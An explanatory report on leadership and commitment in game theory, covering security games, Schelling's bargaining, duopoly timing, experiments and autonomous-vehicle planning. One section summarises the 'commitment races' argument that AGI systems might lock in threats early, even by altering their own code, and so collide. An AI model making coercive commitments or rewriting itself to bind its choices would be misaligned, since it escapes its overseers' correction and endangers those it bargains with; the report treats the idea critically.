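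### Guards who may or may not be watched

A security service usually can't tell whether it is playing a Stackelberg game or a simultaneous one, because it doesn't know what the attacker has observed. It has too few guards to cover every target, so it randomises where they go. If the attacker has watched the place for weeks, he knows the odds when he picks a target, and the service is a Stackelberg leader. If he hasn't, or if the guards are undercover, he picks without knowing the odds and the game is simultaneous.

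Researchers call this a security game, which means that guarding a target makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The two sides' payoffs need not be exact opposites, since an attacker may value a target for its publicity and a defender for the lives at stake. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two systems built on the Stackelberg version, which assumes that the attacker watches the defender before attacking. ARMOR has scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights.

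Suppose a defender has one guard and two terminals, A and B. An attack on a guarded terminal is worth 0 to both sides. The other payoffs are:

| | Attacker, if unguarded | Defender, if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal A** | 3 | −6 |
| **Terminal B** | 1 | −4 |

The guard stands at A with probability *p* and at B otherwise. The attacker's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) from attacking A and *p* from attacking B, and these are equal at *p* = 3/4.

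If the attacker knows *p*, he attacks A when *p* is below 3/4 and B when it is above. While he attacks A, the defender loses 6(1 − *p*) on average and wants *p* as high as possible. Once he switches to B, the defender loses 4*p* on average, which is at least 3. The best commitment is therefore *p* = 3/4. If the attacker breaks the tie there in the defender's favor, he attacks A and the defender's payoff is −1.5. Setting *p* very slightly below 3/4 gives the defender almost the same payoff without relying on the tie.

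If the attacker can't see *p*, the game has one Nash equilibrium. The attacker has to be indifferent, which again requires *p* = 3/4. The defender has to be indifferent too, which requires the attacker to choose A with probability 2/5. The defender's payoff is now −2.4, which is 0.9 lower than when the attacker can see *p*. The guard should still spend three quarters of the time at A.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2010) first presented the general result, and the 2011 article extends it. In any security game where the attacker picks one target, the defender's Nash plans are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. In the example, this payoff is 0.75 at *p* = 3/4 and higher everywhere else. Under one further condition, every Stackelberg plan for the defender also minimizes this payoff, so it is also a Nash plan. The defender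 can then use the Stackelberg plan without finding out whether the attacker is watching.

Korzhyk and colleagues also show that the Nash equilibria of these games are interchangeable, which means that combining the defender's plan from one equilibrium with the attacker's plan from another always gives an equilibrium. The equilibria in the two-car game are not interchangeable. If each car plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they crash.

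Despite the equivalence, the two models differ in what the attacker must know. An attacker who observes the defender needs only to see the plan, but one who chooses without seeing it has to work it out from the defender's payoffs, which he may not know. In both models the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, and ordinary security games become much harder to solve if the attacker may be one of several types.

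### Where the equivalence breaks

The further condition is that any subset of a schedule is also a schedule, which means that if a guard can cover a set of targets together, the defender must also be able to have that guard cover only some of them. This holds at the Los Angeles airport, where each unit covers one place at a time. It can fail for air marshals, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back, and covering one flight may mean covering the other.

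A small example shows why it matters. One marshal can fly an outbound flight and its return, or stay on the ground, but can't cover one flight alone. The payoffs are:

| | Attacker: unguarded / guarded | Defender: unguarded / guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Outbound flight** | 3 / 0 | −2 / 0 |
| **Return flight** | 2 / 1 | −10 / −6 |

If the attacker isn't watching, the marshal should always fly, because a guard helps on either flight. The attacker expects this and chooses the return flight, and the defender gets −6. If the attacker is watching, the marshal does better by flying only half the time. Both flights are then worth 1.5 to the attacker. Assuming the tie breaks in the defender's favour, the attacker chooses the flight where an attack does less harm, and the defender gets −1. The Stackelberg plan leaves the marshal on the ground half the time only to influence the attacker's choice, so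 that time is wasted if the attacker isn't watching.

If the marshal could cover the return flight alone, the conflict would disappear. The defender would always guard the return flight and guard the outbound flight two times in three, which would draw the attack to the outbound flight and limit the defender's average loss to 2/3. This is also a Nash plan, because if an attacker who cannot see the defender's choice attacks the return flight, the defender loses nothing by leaving the outbound flight partly open.

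With the flights tied together, the defender has to estimate how likely it is that someone is watching. Suppose the attacker watches with probability *w*, and attacks the return flight if he hasn't watched. Flying half the time gives the defender −1 if the attacker watches and −8 if he doesn't, while always flying gives −6 either way. Flying half the time is therefore better if *w* is above 2/7. A modest suspicion of surveillance is enough to justify the Stackelberg plan here, but other payoffs would change the threshold. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model of this uncertainty as a first step toward the cases their theorem does not cover.

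Such cases seem to be rare when the attacker attacks a single target. Korzhyk and colleagues ran experiments on games that violate the condition, and in almost all of them the Stackelberg plan was also a Nash plan. This doesn't rule out the problem in any particular game, and the example with two flights was easy to build.

If the attacker can hit several targets at once, the equivalence can fail even when the guards face no scheduling constraints, and in the experiments it failed in a relatively large number of games. When the attacker can't observe the defender's choice, the defender puts guards wherever they reduce the expected damage most. Being observed means the defender also has to consider where each attack would go in response, and it may hold guards back from one target to keep an attack from moving to a worse place.

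### Watching for a limited time

Attackers who watch don't learn the exact odds either, but estimate them from a limited number of days. In the two-terminal example, suppose the attacker watches for 100 days, then attacks B if the guard stood at A on more than 75 of them, and A otherwise. If the guard follows the 75% plan, the count exceeds 75 by chance about 46% of the time. The defender then averages about −2.2, much closer to the −2.4 it gets against an attacker who sees nothing than to the −1.5 the plan was meant to give. The plan makes the attacker exactly indifferent between the terminals, so even a tiny error in his estimate can lead him to attack the one that is worse for the defender.

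The defender can protect itself by leaving a margin. If the guard stands at A only 70% of the time, the count exceeds 75 in about 11% of cases, and the defender averages about −1.9. The margin doesn't lower the defender's payoff against an attacker who doesn't watch and plays his Nash equilibrium strategy, because his mixture gives the defender −2.4 under every roster. A longer watch would allow a smaller margin, so in this game the defender gains when the attacker watches patiently and counts carefully.

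## How players compete to commit first

Airport guards lead because their roster is set before an attack, and textbook examples specify which firm moves first. When two drivers reach a gap at the same moment, nothing determines who leads. Each would rather lead, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit to taking the gap, each ends up worse off than if they had yielded to the other.

### Giving up one's own options

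*An Essay on Bargaining* (Thomas Schelling, 1956), reprinted in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, is the classic account of how a player can make itself the leader. Schelling's central claim is that a bargainer can gain power over the other side by giving up some of his own freedom to choose.

In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would walk away, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

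The bet has to be visible to the seller and irreversible. If the seller doesn't know about it, the buyer has only made it harder for himself to buy the house. If the seller can reach the third party, he can offer them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling notes that many contractual commitments only shift the bargaining to someone else in this way.

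Schelling also describes a driver who speeds up until he can't stop, so that the other driver, if he realises this, has to yield. This is a version of Chicken, a game in which the driver who gives way loses. An article in the New Statesman describes another tactic for Chicken, throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A driver who does this while both cars are still approaching becomes the leader, because only the other driver can still yield.

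If Car 1's wheel flies out while Car 2's driver is looking in the mirror, Car 2 may still go, and both get −10. Schelling makes the same point with two people who bargain by post using an oath that binds them as soon as they sign. If their letters cross, both are bound to incompatible demands. Someone known to be unreachable has an advantage, because the other side knows that no message can deter him from committing.

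Suppose both drivers can throw out their wheels, and each decides without seeing what the other does. A driver who keeps the wheel then sees whether the other has thrown theirs, and yields if so. If both keep their wheels, they play the mixed equilibrium, worth −5/6 to each. If the other driver throws with probability *t*, the expected payoffs are

- from throwing: −10*t* + 1(1 − *t*) = 1 − 11*t*
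- from keeping: 0*t* − (5/6)(1 − *t*)

These are equal at *t* = 11/71, or about 15%. In this equilibrium the cars crash in 4.4% of encounters, compared with 2.8% when nobody can remove a wheel. With these payoffs, being able to remove a wheel still raises the drivers' average payoff from −0.83 to −0.70, because a wheel on the road often settles who goes and the cars spend less time standing still.

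### Choosing when to move

In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (1988; journal version 1990), Hamilton and Slutsky let two firms determine the order of moves themselves. In one version, each firm first announces whether it will act early or late, and must keep to that choice. The firms then choose their outputs or prices in that order, or simultaneously if both picked the same period.

For the two firms that choose outputs, the payoffs worked out earlier give this table:

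| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 late** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Firm 1 earns more by choosing early whatever Firm 2 does. It gets 16 instead of 9 if Firm 2 chooses early, and 18 instead of 16 if Firm 2 chooses late. The same is true for Firm 2, so both choose early and get the simultaneous outcome. Because both firms can lead, neither gains from the chance to do so.

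With prices, following is the better role, and the table changes:

| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 16, 16 | 18, 25 |
| **Firm 1 late** | 25, 18 | 16, 16 |

Now each firm wants to do the opposite of the other. In each of the two pure equilibria, one firm moves first and the other second, and both firms prefer either order to choosing simultaneously. A sequence emerges, but each firm would rather go second, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one will.

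*Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium (1999)* works out the conditions on demand and costs under which firms move simultaneously or sequentially. It largely confirms that firms choosing quantities will move simultaneously, but finds that sequential moves are natural under some restrictive conditions. In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, an experiment on this version of the game, a substantial share of the subjects chose the late period, although theory predicted that both firms would choose the early one.

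The two cars can play the timing game as well. If they pick different periods, the early car goes and gets 1, and the late car gets 0. If they pick the same period, they play the simultaneous game, and a reasonable guess is that each gets −5/6. So each car wants to be early if the other is late and late if the other is early, which is the original problem again. The extra stage still helps a little, because in the mixed equilibrium each car picks early with probability 11/16, they choose different periods 43% of the time, and the average payoff rises from −0.83 to −0.26.

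### Which firm dares to lead

Hamilton and Slutsky's other version is closer to Schelling's problem. In the first period, each firm either commits to an output or waits, without knowing what its rival is doing. A firm that waits sees any first-period commitment before it chooses. Limiting the two firms to the leader's output of 6 or waiting gives:

| | Firm 2 commits to 6 | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
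| **Firm 1 commits to 6** | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Committing earns a firm 2 more than waiting if its rival waits, but 9 less if its rival also commits, because their total output of 12 drives the price to zero. The full game, where firms can commit to any output, has three pure equilibria. In two of them, one firm leads and the other waits. In the third, both commit to 4. Hamilton and Slutsky exclude the third because waiting is never worse than committing to 4. If the rival waits, the firm gets 16 either way, and if the rival commits, a firm that waited can respond to the rival's output.

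This leaves two equilibria and no way to choose which of two identical firms leads. Stackelberg himself thought theory couldn't predict in general which firm would win the lead. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996, journal version 1999), Van Damme and Hurkens found an answer for firms with different costs by using risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer for players who are unsure which to expect.

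To see how it works, suppose Firm 1 now pays 1 for each unit it makes, while Firm 2 still produces for free. Their leader outputs become 5 and 6.5, and each firm's own profits are:

| | Rival waits: commit / wait | Rival commits: commit / wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 (cost 1)** | 12.5 / 11.1 | −2.5 / 5.1 |
| **Firm 2 (no cost)** | 21.1 / 18.8 | 3.3 / 12.3 |

Firm 1, the high-cost firm, should commit only if it thinks the chance that Firm 2 commits is below about 16%. For Firm 2, the low-cost firm, the threshold is about 21%. Committing is therefore riskier for the high-cost firm, and risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the low-cost firm leads. Van Damme and Hurkens prove, with much more work, that the same result holds when the firms can commit to any output.

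Van Damme and Hurkens point out that this result is fragile. If the firms have a second period in which to commit before the final one, the high-cost firm leads instead. The low-cost firm loses nothing by waiting, because it will lead in the second period if nobody commits in the first. The high-cost firm knows this, so it can safely commit at once. Adding another period makes the low-cost firm the leader again. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that fixed periods are a poor model of commitment when there are more than two of them. Their theorem supports the idea that the player with less to fear from a collision will lead, but a small change in the schedule can make the other firm lead.

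### Followers who won't follow

Huck, Müller and Normann tested the commit-or-wait game on 70 students in Berlin in *To commit or not to commit* (1999; journal version 2002). In the simpler of their two designs, 40 students chose among three outputs. Payoffs were four times those of the two identical firms above, so a successful leader earned 72, its follower 36, and each firm in the simultaneous equilibrium 64.

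Only 10 of the 200 pairings (5%) ended in a Stackelberg equilibrium, and 90 ended in the simultaneous-move equilibrium. The share of Stackelberg outcomes was about the same in the larger design, where the students chose from 13 outputs and played 30 rounds.

The followers' behavior explains this better than collisions do, because in the simpler design no two students ever committed to the leader's output against each other. Followers faced a leader committed to the high output 27 times and cut their own output, as theory predicts, in only 10 of them. In the other 17, they punished the leader by producing more than was in their own interest, which typically reduced the follower's earnings from 36 to 32 and the leader's from 72 to 48. Students who committed to the high output earned 51.8 on average, while those who waited earned 62.6.

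In the larger design, followers became less compliant with practice. Their best response was to cut output by half a unit for each unit the leader added. In the first 15 rounds they cut it by only about 0.15, and in the last 15 they raised it by 0.44. They had learned to reward modest leaders and punish greedy ones, and they did this more than followers in an earlier experiment where the experimenters assigned the roles.

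Followers did cooperate in the envelope experiment described earlier, but resisting there would have cost them two thirds of their earnings, compared with one ninth here. Perhaps people also more readily accept a leader appointed by someone else. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) offers another explanation, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. With realistic levels of reasoning, the model rules out the Stackelberg equilibria and produces simultaneous-move outcomes and outcomes in which leaders commit to less than the full leader's output.

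### Impasse between rational bargainers

Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of bargaining showed that two sides can fail to reach a deal without either making a mistake, even when both know there is something to share. Each side makes a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement when large losses from backing down are unlikely. The likely reason is that each side expects the other to give way, so both demand a lot, and sometimes both find that they can't back down.

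In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) model two sides that can each try to commit at a small cost, with each attempt succeeding with probability *q*. If *q* is below 1, only one outcome survives when players repeatedly discard inferior strategies, and it ends in impasse with probability *q*².

A stripped-down version shows why. Two sides share a pie worth 1. Each can try to commit to taking all of it. If exactly one attempt sticks, that side gets everything, and if both stick, neither gets anything. If neither sticks, they split the pie evenly. Leaving out the small cost, the payoffs are:

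| Chance that an attempt sticks | Chance of impasse if both try | Each side's payoff if both try | Payoff from holding back while the other tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.495 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.095 | 0.05 |

Each side would get 0.5 if neither tried to commit. But in every row, a side does better by trying than by holding back, because the other side's attempt may fail, and a side that succeeds then gets the whole pie.

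The small cost of committing rules out a compromise in which both sides commit to half. If one side has committed to half, the other can get half without committing and save the cost. But then the first side should have asked for everything.

If attempts never fail, a side that expects the other to commit has no reason to make a costly attempt of its own. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three outcomes in this case. In two of them, one side takes everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. In a simplified version of the model, each side in the third outcome tries to commit with probability 1 − 2*c*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt. If *c* is 1% of the pie, the two sides reach an impasse 96% of the time.

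The result depends on how bad a collision is compared with giving way. In the pie example, an impasse is no worse than giving way completely, since both leave a side with nothing. In the two-car game, giving way is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10. If either driver's attempt to get rid of the wheel can fail, it makes sense for both to try only when an attempt succeeds less than about 15% of the time. Above that, a driver who expects the other to try does better by not trying.

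Later models also give less extreme results. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random and bargainers can make new ones. Both sides start with incompatible demands, and they agree once one side's commitment has worn off. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the deal. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit goes to zero, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, weighted by their bargaining power. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* shows that with more than two parties, an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, but every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule, where the others can leave out a member who holds out for too much.

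People may also bargain less aggressively than these models assume. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of subjects divide 12 euros. One subject proposed a division and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When responders could commit in advance to a minimum, theory predicted that they would demand 10 euros, but they mostly asked for half or slightly more. When both sides could commit simultaneously, both settled on half, and in the late rounds almost every pair reached a deal. Pairs who couldn't commit failed to agree more often. However, commitments in this experiment never failed, so it doesn't test the case in which Ellingsen and Miettinen predict impasse most firmly. Dividing 12 euros between equals also has an obvious fair split, which many disputes lack.

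### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Kokotajlo argues that an agent that chooses only by expected consequences, and ignores how its options came about, will give in to a credible commitment because resisting would only make things worse for it. Such an agent will also make commitments of its own whenever it expects others to give in.

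Agents might not give in. The students in Berlin often didn't, and a person who hands over lunch money to one bully encourages others. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation usually protects people, but expects it to protect them less when the stakes are high enough. He also answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, partly by arguing that an AGI could commit itself by altering its own code. Schelling had remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit. If Kokotajlo is right, machines would not face that obstacle, which has kept most human bargaining out of this trap.

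Others gain nothing by committing against an agent they know will resist. But a policy of resisting works only if they learn of it before they commit, so the policy is itself an early commitment.

The next step in the argument is that agents will commit too soon. A commitment is early if the agent has learned little about the others when it commits, regardless of clock time, as with Schelling's crossing letters. An agent that stops to think may learn of someone else's commitment and have to submit to it. The agents would gain as a group from learning more first, but each gains by committing before the others.

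Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that even a capable agent that weighs the value of further thought will commit sooner than it otherwise should, because of the pressure to be early. He is answering the objection that such an agent would see the danger and choose a wiser commitment. Another objection is that an agent that falls for "commit now, before the others do" will fall for many other silly arguments and so be harmless. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

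The models above suggest that fear of a collision slows the race to commit whenever a collision is much worse than giving way. In the wheel-throwing game, each driver commits only 15% of the time, and the high-cost firm holds back if it sees a 16% risk that its rival will commit. They also suggest that the race is hardest to stop where giving way means losing nearly everything, or where commitments often fail.

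Commitments can conflict when each side makes them without knowing the other's, even if both sides mean to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

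The two standards can easily disagree. Suppose A and B are dividing ten units, and B can use at most five. The Nash solution, with equal weights, gives each of them five. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could hope for, which is ten for A and five for B, so A gets about 6.7 and B about 3.3. If A is committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 11.7 units, and each sees the other's demand as unfair.

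Players whose commitments collide could still try to undo them. Schelling points out that both sides want this once a threat has failed, but different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes, so they may still be unable to cooperate. Kokotajlo calls his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, and isn't certain the problem is big. The collision is the best-supported step in the argument, since Ellingsen and Miettinen derive it for fully rational bargainers. The claim that powerful agents would commit before thinking about collisions is much more speculative.

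### Making the collision cheaper

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) proposes a way to reduce the damage without settling who should win. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that does this no matter how the players would have played the original game, so nobody has to predict their play.

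Suppose the owners of the two cars agree that the cars will choose as they always would, but exchange their choices by radio before acting. If both have chosen Go, both stop, and each gets −1 instead of −10. Every other outcome stays the same. If the cars were playing the mixed equilibrium, this agreement raises each car's average payoff from −0.83 to −0.58. It changes nothing if one of them was always going to yield.

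The rule is safe only if the cars keep choosing as though they could crash. If they acted on the milder payoff, they might go more often, and two cars that used to pass smoothly could stop each other. Each owner must also trust the other car to follow the rule.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players that act through computer programs able to read each other's code. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each prefers a program that will renegotiate a bad outcome. This guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which for the cars would be the 0 a car gets by yielding. The guarantee doesn't determine which car gets the 1. It also depends on programs that can read each other, which human drivers don't have.

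### The car that always stops

A player known to be unable to commit lets the other side lead. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) analyses crossing the street as a game of Chicken between a pedestrian and a car. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver takes a risk, because the driver may be distracted, drunk or aggressive. A self-driving car that always stops for people removes that risk, so the pedestrian can go first every time.

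The two-car payoffs show that a little doubt about whether a driver will stop is enough to keep pedestrians waiting. Suppose the pedestrian's payoff from being hit is −1,000 and the other payoffs stay the same. The earlier calculation for a follower who sometimes fails to respond then gives a much stricter threshold, and the pedestrian does better by stepping out only if the car fails to stop less than once in 1,001 times. The pedestrian therefore waits for a human driver who fails once in 500 times, but steps out in front of an automated car that fails once in 10,000 times, and that car has to yield.

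Schelling wrote that freedom may be the "freedom to capitulate". An automated car has that freedom because it can always stop, and everyone knows it will. Millard-Ball expects this disadvantage to slow automated cars in cities and perhaps deter buyers, while making streets better for pedestrians.

The pedestrian also has to be able to tell which cars are automated. If half the cars on a street are automated and look like the rest, the average car in this example fails to stop about once in 950 times, and the pedestrian is still better off waiting. Once automated cars make up more than about 53% of the traffic, it becomes worthwhile to step out in front of any car, including those with human drivers.

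## When two drivers disagree about who leads

Many planning programs for automated cars predict that every other vehicle will hold its speed or follow one of a few fixed paths. A car can get stuck if its planner doesn't expect others to make room. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) gives the example of an automated car that approaches a parked fire truck from behind while another car drives alongside in the next lane. If the planner expects the other car to keep its speed, the automated car can only brake and wait for the lane to clear. A human driver might start to move across, and the other driver might slow down to let them in.

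Engineers adopted Stackelberg models to account for this response. The planner treats its own car as the leader and picks the manoeuvre that should work best once the other driver responds. Geary and colleagues add that Stackelberg games are easier to solve than other kinds of game. In the two-car game, for example, backward induction gives a single answer once the leader is known, while the simultaneous game has three equilibria.

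The saving in computing time is less clear when cars can vary their speed and steering continuously. In *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022) solved the same three-car scenario as a Stackelberg game, which took 0.0129 seconds per step on average, and as a Nash game, which took 0.0116. In a chain of leaders and followers, the computation grows exponentially with the number of cars.

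### Rules for assigning the lead

A Stackelberg planner needs a designated leader before it can solve the game, and published models choose the leader in different ways. The simplest rule makes the car doing the planning the leader. If two automated cars both follow this rule, each will plan as the leader.

Other models choose the leader by a feature of the situation that both drivers could in principle observe. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) gives the lead to the driver who wants to change lanes, even if that driver isn't physically in front, because that driver starts the chain of decisions. Hang and colleagues give the lead to the car that will be first to reach the conflict point, where the two paths meet. They calculate each car's arrival time by dividing its distance from that point by its speed.

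Drivers can easily disagree about who will arrive first when their arrival times are close. Suppose Driver 1 is 20 metres from the conflict point, Driver 2 is 21 metres away, and both travel at 10 metres per second. Driver 1 will arrive after 2 seconds and Driver 2 after 2.1, so Driver 1 should lead. If each overestimates the other's distance by 10%, Driver 1 expects Driver 2 after 2.31 seconds and Driver 2 expects Driver 1 after 2.2, so both take the lead. If each underestimates the other's distance by 10%, both decide to follow. A driver can also take the lead under this rule by speeding up.

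Agreement about who leads doesn't guarantee a comfortable safety margin either. In one test by Hang and colleagues, three automated cars turned left across each other's paths. Each car had an aggressiveness setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how heavily it weighted speed relative to safety. With all three set to 0.5, the minimum time to collision between the first two cars was 3.82 seconds in the Stackelberg solution. With the first car set to 0.8 and the second to 0.9, that minimum fell to 0.80 seconds.

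A rule that gave the lead to the faster road user would usually favour a car over a pedestrian, but it wouldn't decide who leads when two cars are going at the same speed. Encounters between cars are also harder to model on streets with few signs or markings. Johora, Yang and colleagues (2021) used game theory to model how pedestrians and cars share such streets in Germany, China and the United States in *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users*, but they left out complex encounters between cars.

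### A follower who prepares for the worst

Traffic law already contains rules about who goes first. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, turned these into a procedure for junctions without lights or signs, which compares the cars two at a time:

1. If both cars are inside the junction, the one closer to its exit leads.
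2. Otherwise, the car that is closer to entering the junction, or has already entered it, leads.
3. If the distances are too similar for a driver to tell apart, and the cars come from neighbouring roads, the car on the right leads.
4. If this doesn't settle it either, a car going straight leads a car that is turning.

If none of the rules applies, both cars act as followers.

Li and colleagues also changed how the follower decides. Drivers react with a delay, so a follower can't see what the leader is doing at that instant and respond to it. Their follower instead looks at the worst thing that could happen after each of its options and picks the option whose worst case is least bad. This is called a maximin strategy:

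$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; \min_{x} \; u_F(x, y)$$

In the two-car game, the worst outcome of going is a crash, worth −10, and the worst outcome of yielding is a standstill, worth −1. The follower therefore yields, and the leader knows this and goes. This is the usual Stackelberg outcome, but here the follower doesn't have to observe the leader's move because the drivers already agree on who leads.

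If both cars measure the distances in the same way, the procedure can make both of them followers but never both leaders. Two followers both yield, so an undecided case gives each car a penalty of 1 instead of 10.

Li and colleagues tested the model in simulated junctions with three, four or five roads and between two and ten cars. They ran each combination 100 times and counted a run as a success if every car got through within 60 seconds without a collision. With two or four cars at a junction of three or four roads, every run succeeded. With ten cars at a five-road junction, 84% of runs succeeded. With six cars at a four-road junction, 3% of runs failed. Almost half failed under an earlier scheme in which cars chose between stopping and going.

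These results show that the rules work well when every car applies them, but cars with different rules could still come into conflict. Suppose one car follows Yoo and Langari's rule and leads because it is changing lanes, while the car beside it follows Hang and colleagues' rule and leads because it will reach the conflict point first. Both cars would then go, even though each is following a sensible published rule.

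### Role conflict in a lane change

Geary and colleagues call this problem "conflict", and this report calls it role conflict. By their definition, it occurs when players who haven't agreed on who leads arrive at different pure-strategy equilibria, where no player randomizes. In the two-car game, each driver aims for the equilibrium that fits the role they think they have, so two drivers who both try to lead crash, and two who both try to follow stand still.

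Disagreement about roles does no harm if both orders of play lead to the same equilibrium. Suppose Car 2 has plenty of time and prefers to wait, so it gets 0.5 from letting Car 1 through and 0 from going first. Car 1 goes if it leads, and it still goes if Car 2 leads, because Car 2 chooses to yield.

To measure the harm, Geary and colleagues simulated the lane change from the fire-truck example. Car 1 starts in the left lane and can merge ahead of Car 2 or behind it. Car 2 can continue or yield. The goal for both is to drive in the right-hand lane at the speed limit of 15 metres per second. Each car plans both cars' paths for the next four seconds, follows its own for 0.4 seconds, and then plans again. It always has the other car's position but not its plan, and it never revises its assumption about who leads.

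Geary and colleagues varied the starting positions by up to one and a half car lengths and recorded how long it took for both cars to achieve their objectives. They stopped each run after ten seconds and gave every failure, including collisions, the maximum score.

| Who each car thinks leads | What the cars try to do | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Both think Car 1 leads | Car 1 merges ahead, Car 2 yields | 6.25 s |
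| Both think Car 2 leads | Car 1 merges behind, Car 2 continues | 4.87 s |
| Each thinks it leads | Car 1 merges ahead, Car 2 continues | 9.89 s |
| Each thinks it follows | Car 1 merges behind, Car 2 yields | 10.0 s |

The last two averages mostly reflect failures. An average of 10.0 seconds means practically no run succeeded. If a successful run takes five or six seconds, an average of 9.89 means only two or three runs in a hundred succeeded. The averages also don't show how severe the failures were, because a crash and a standstill get the same score.

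Even when the drivers agreed about who led, the cars could still collide if Car 2 started ahead and Car 1 was supposed to merge in front of it. The simulation is harsher than most real traffic, because real drivers usually give up when they see that the other car won't yield, and the simulated cars never did.

### Altruism and the Area of Conflict

Geary and colleagues describe two ways to resolve role conflict. The players can agree on roles before they start, or a designer can change their payoffs so that they reach the same equilibrium whoever leads. Geary and colleagues use the second method, including the other car's payoff in each car's own.

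Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two cars' ordinary payoffs, and let $\alpha_1$ be Car 1's altruism, a number between 0 and 1. Car 1 then decides according to

$$r_1^* = (1 - \alpha_1)\, r_1 + \alpha_1\, r_2$$

A car with altruism 0 cares only about itself, and a car with altruism 1 cares only about the other. In the two-car game, Car 1 has altruism $\alpha_1$. It gets $1 - \alpha_1$ from going first and $\alpha_1$ from letting Car 2 go first, so it prefers to go first if $\alpha_1$ is below 1/2. Likewise, Car 2 prefers to go first if its altruism $\alpha_2$ is below 1/2.

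If one car is above 1/2 and the other below, both prefer the same car to go first, and it no longer matters who leads. If both are below 1/2, each wants to go first. If both are above 1/2, each wants the other to go first, and the role conflict returns.

The Area of Conflict measures how often this happens. Each point in a square represents a pair of altruism levels, with Car 1's along one side and Car 2's along the other. The Area of Conflict is the share of the square where the cars' preferences clash. Under this altruism model, they clash in two quarters of the square, so it is 0.5. In the plain game, altruism plays no part and they clash everywhere, so it is 1.

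The Area of Conflict calculation uses only the outcomes in which one car goes and the other yields. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives these outcomes the same payoffs of 1 and 0 as in the two-car game. It uses −1 instead of −10 for a crash, but this doesn't change the Area of Conflict.

The area is smaller when one car has more at stake. Let $A$ be the amount Car 1 gains by going first instead of second, and $B$ the corresponding amount for Car 2. Car 1 wants to go first if $\alpha_1 < A/(A+B)$ and Car 2 if $\alpha_2 < B/(A+B)$, which gives

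$$\text{Area of Conflict} = \frac{2AB}{(A+B)^2}$$

This is 0.5 when the stakes are equal and 0.375 when one car has three times as much to gain as the other.

### Augmented altruism

In the altruism model, Car 1 considers Car 2's ordinary payoff but ignores the fact that Car 2 may care about Car 1. Geary and colleagues' augmented altruism corrects this by having each car consider what the other actually values:

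$$r_1^* = (1 - \alpha_1)\, r_1 + \alpha_1\, r_2^*, \qquad r_2^* = (1 - \alpha_2)\, r_2 + \alpha_2\, r_1^*$$

Solving the two equations together gives

$$r_1^* = \frac{(1-\alpha_1)\, r_1 + \alpha_1(1-\alpha_2)\, r_2}{1 - \alpha_1\alpha_2}$$

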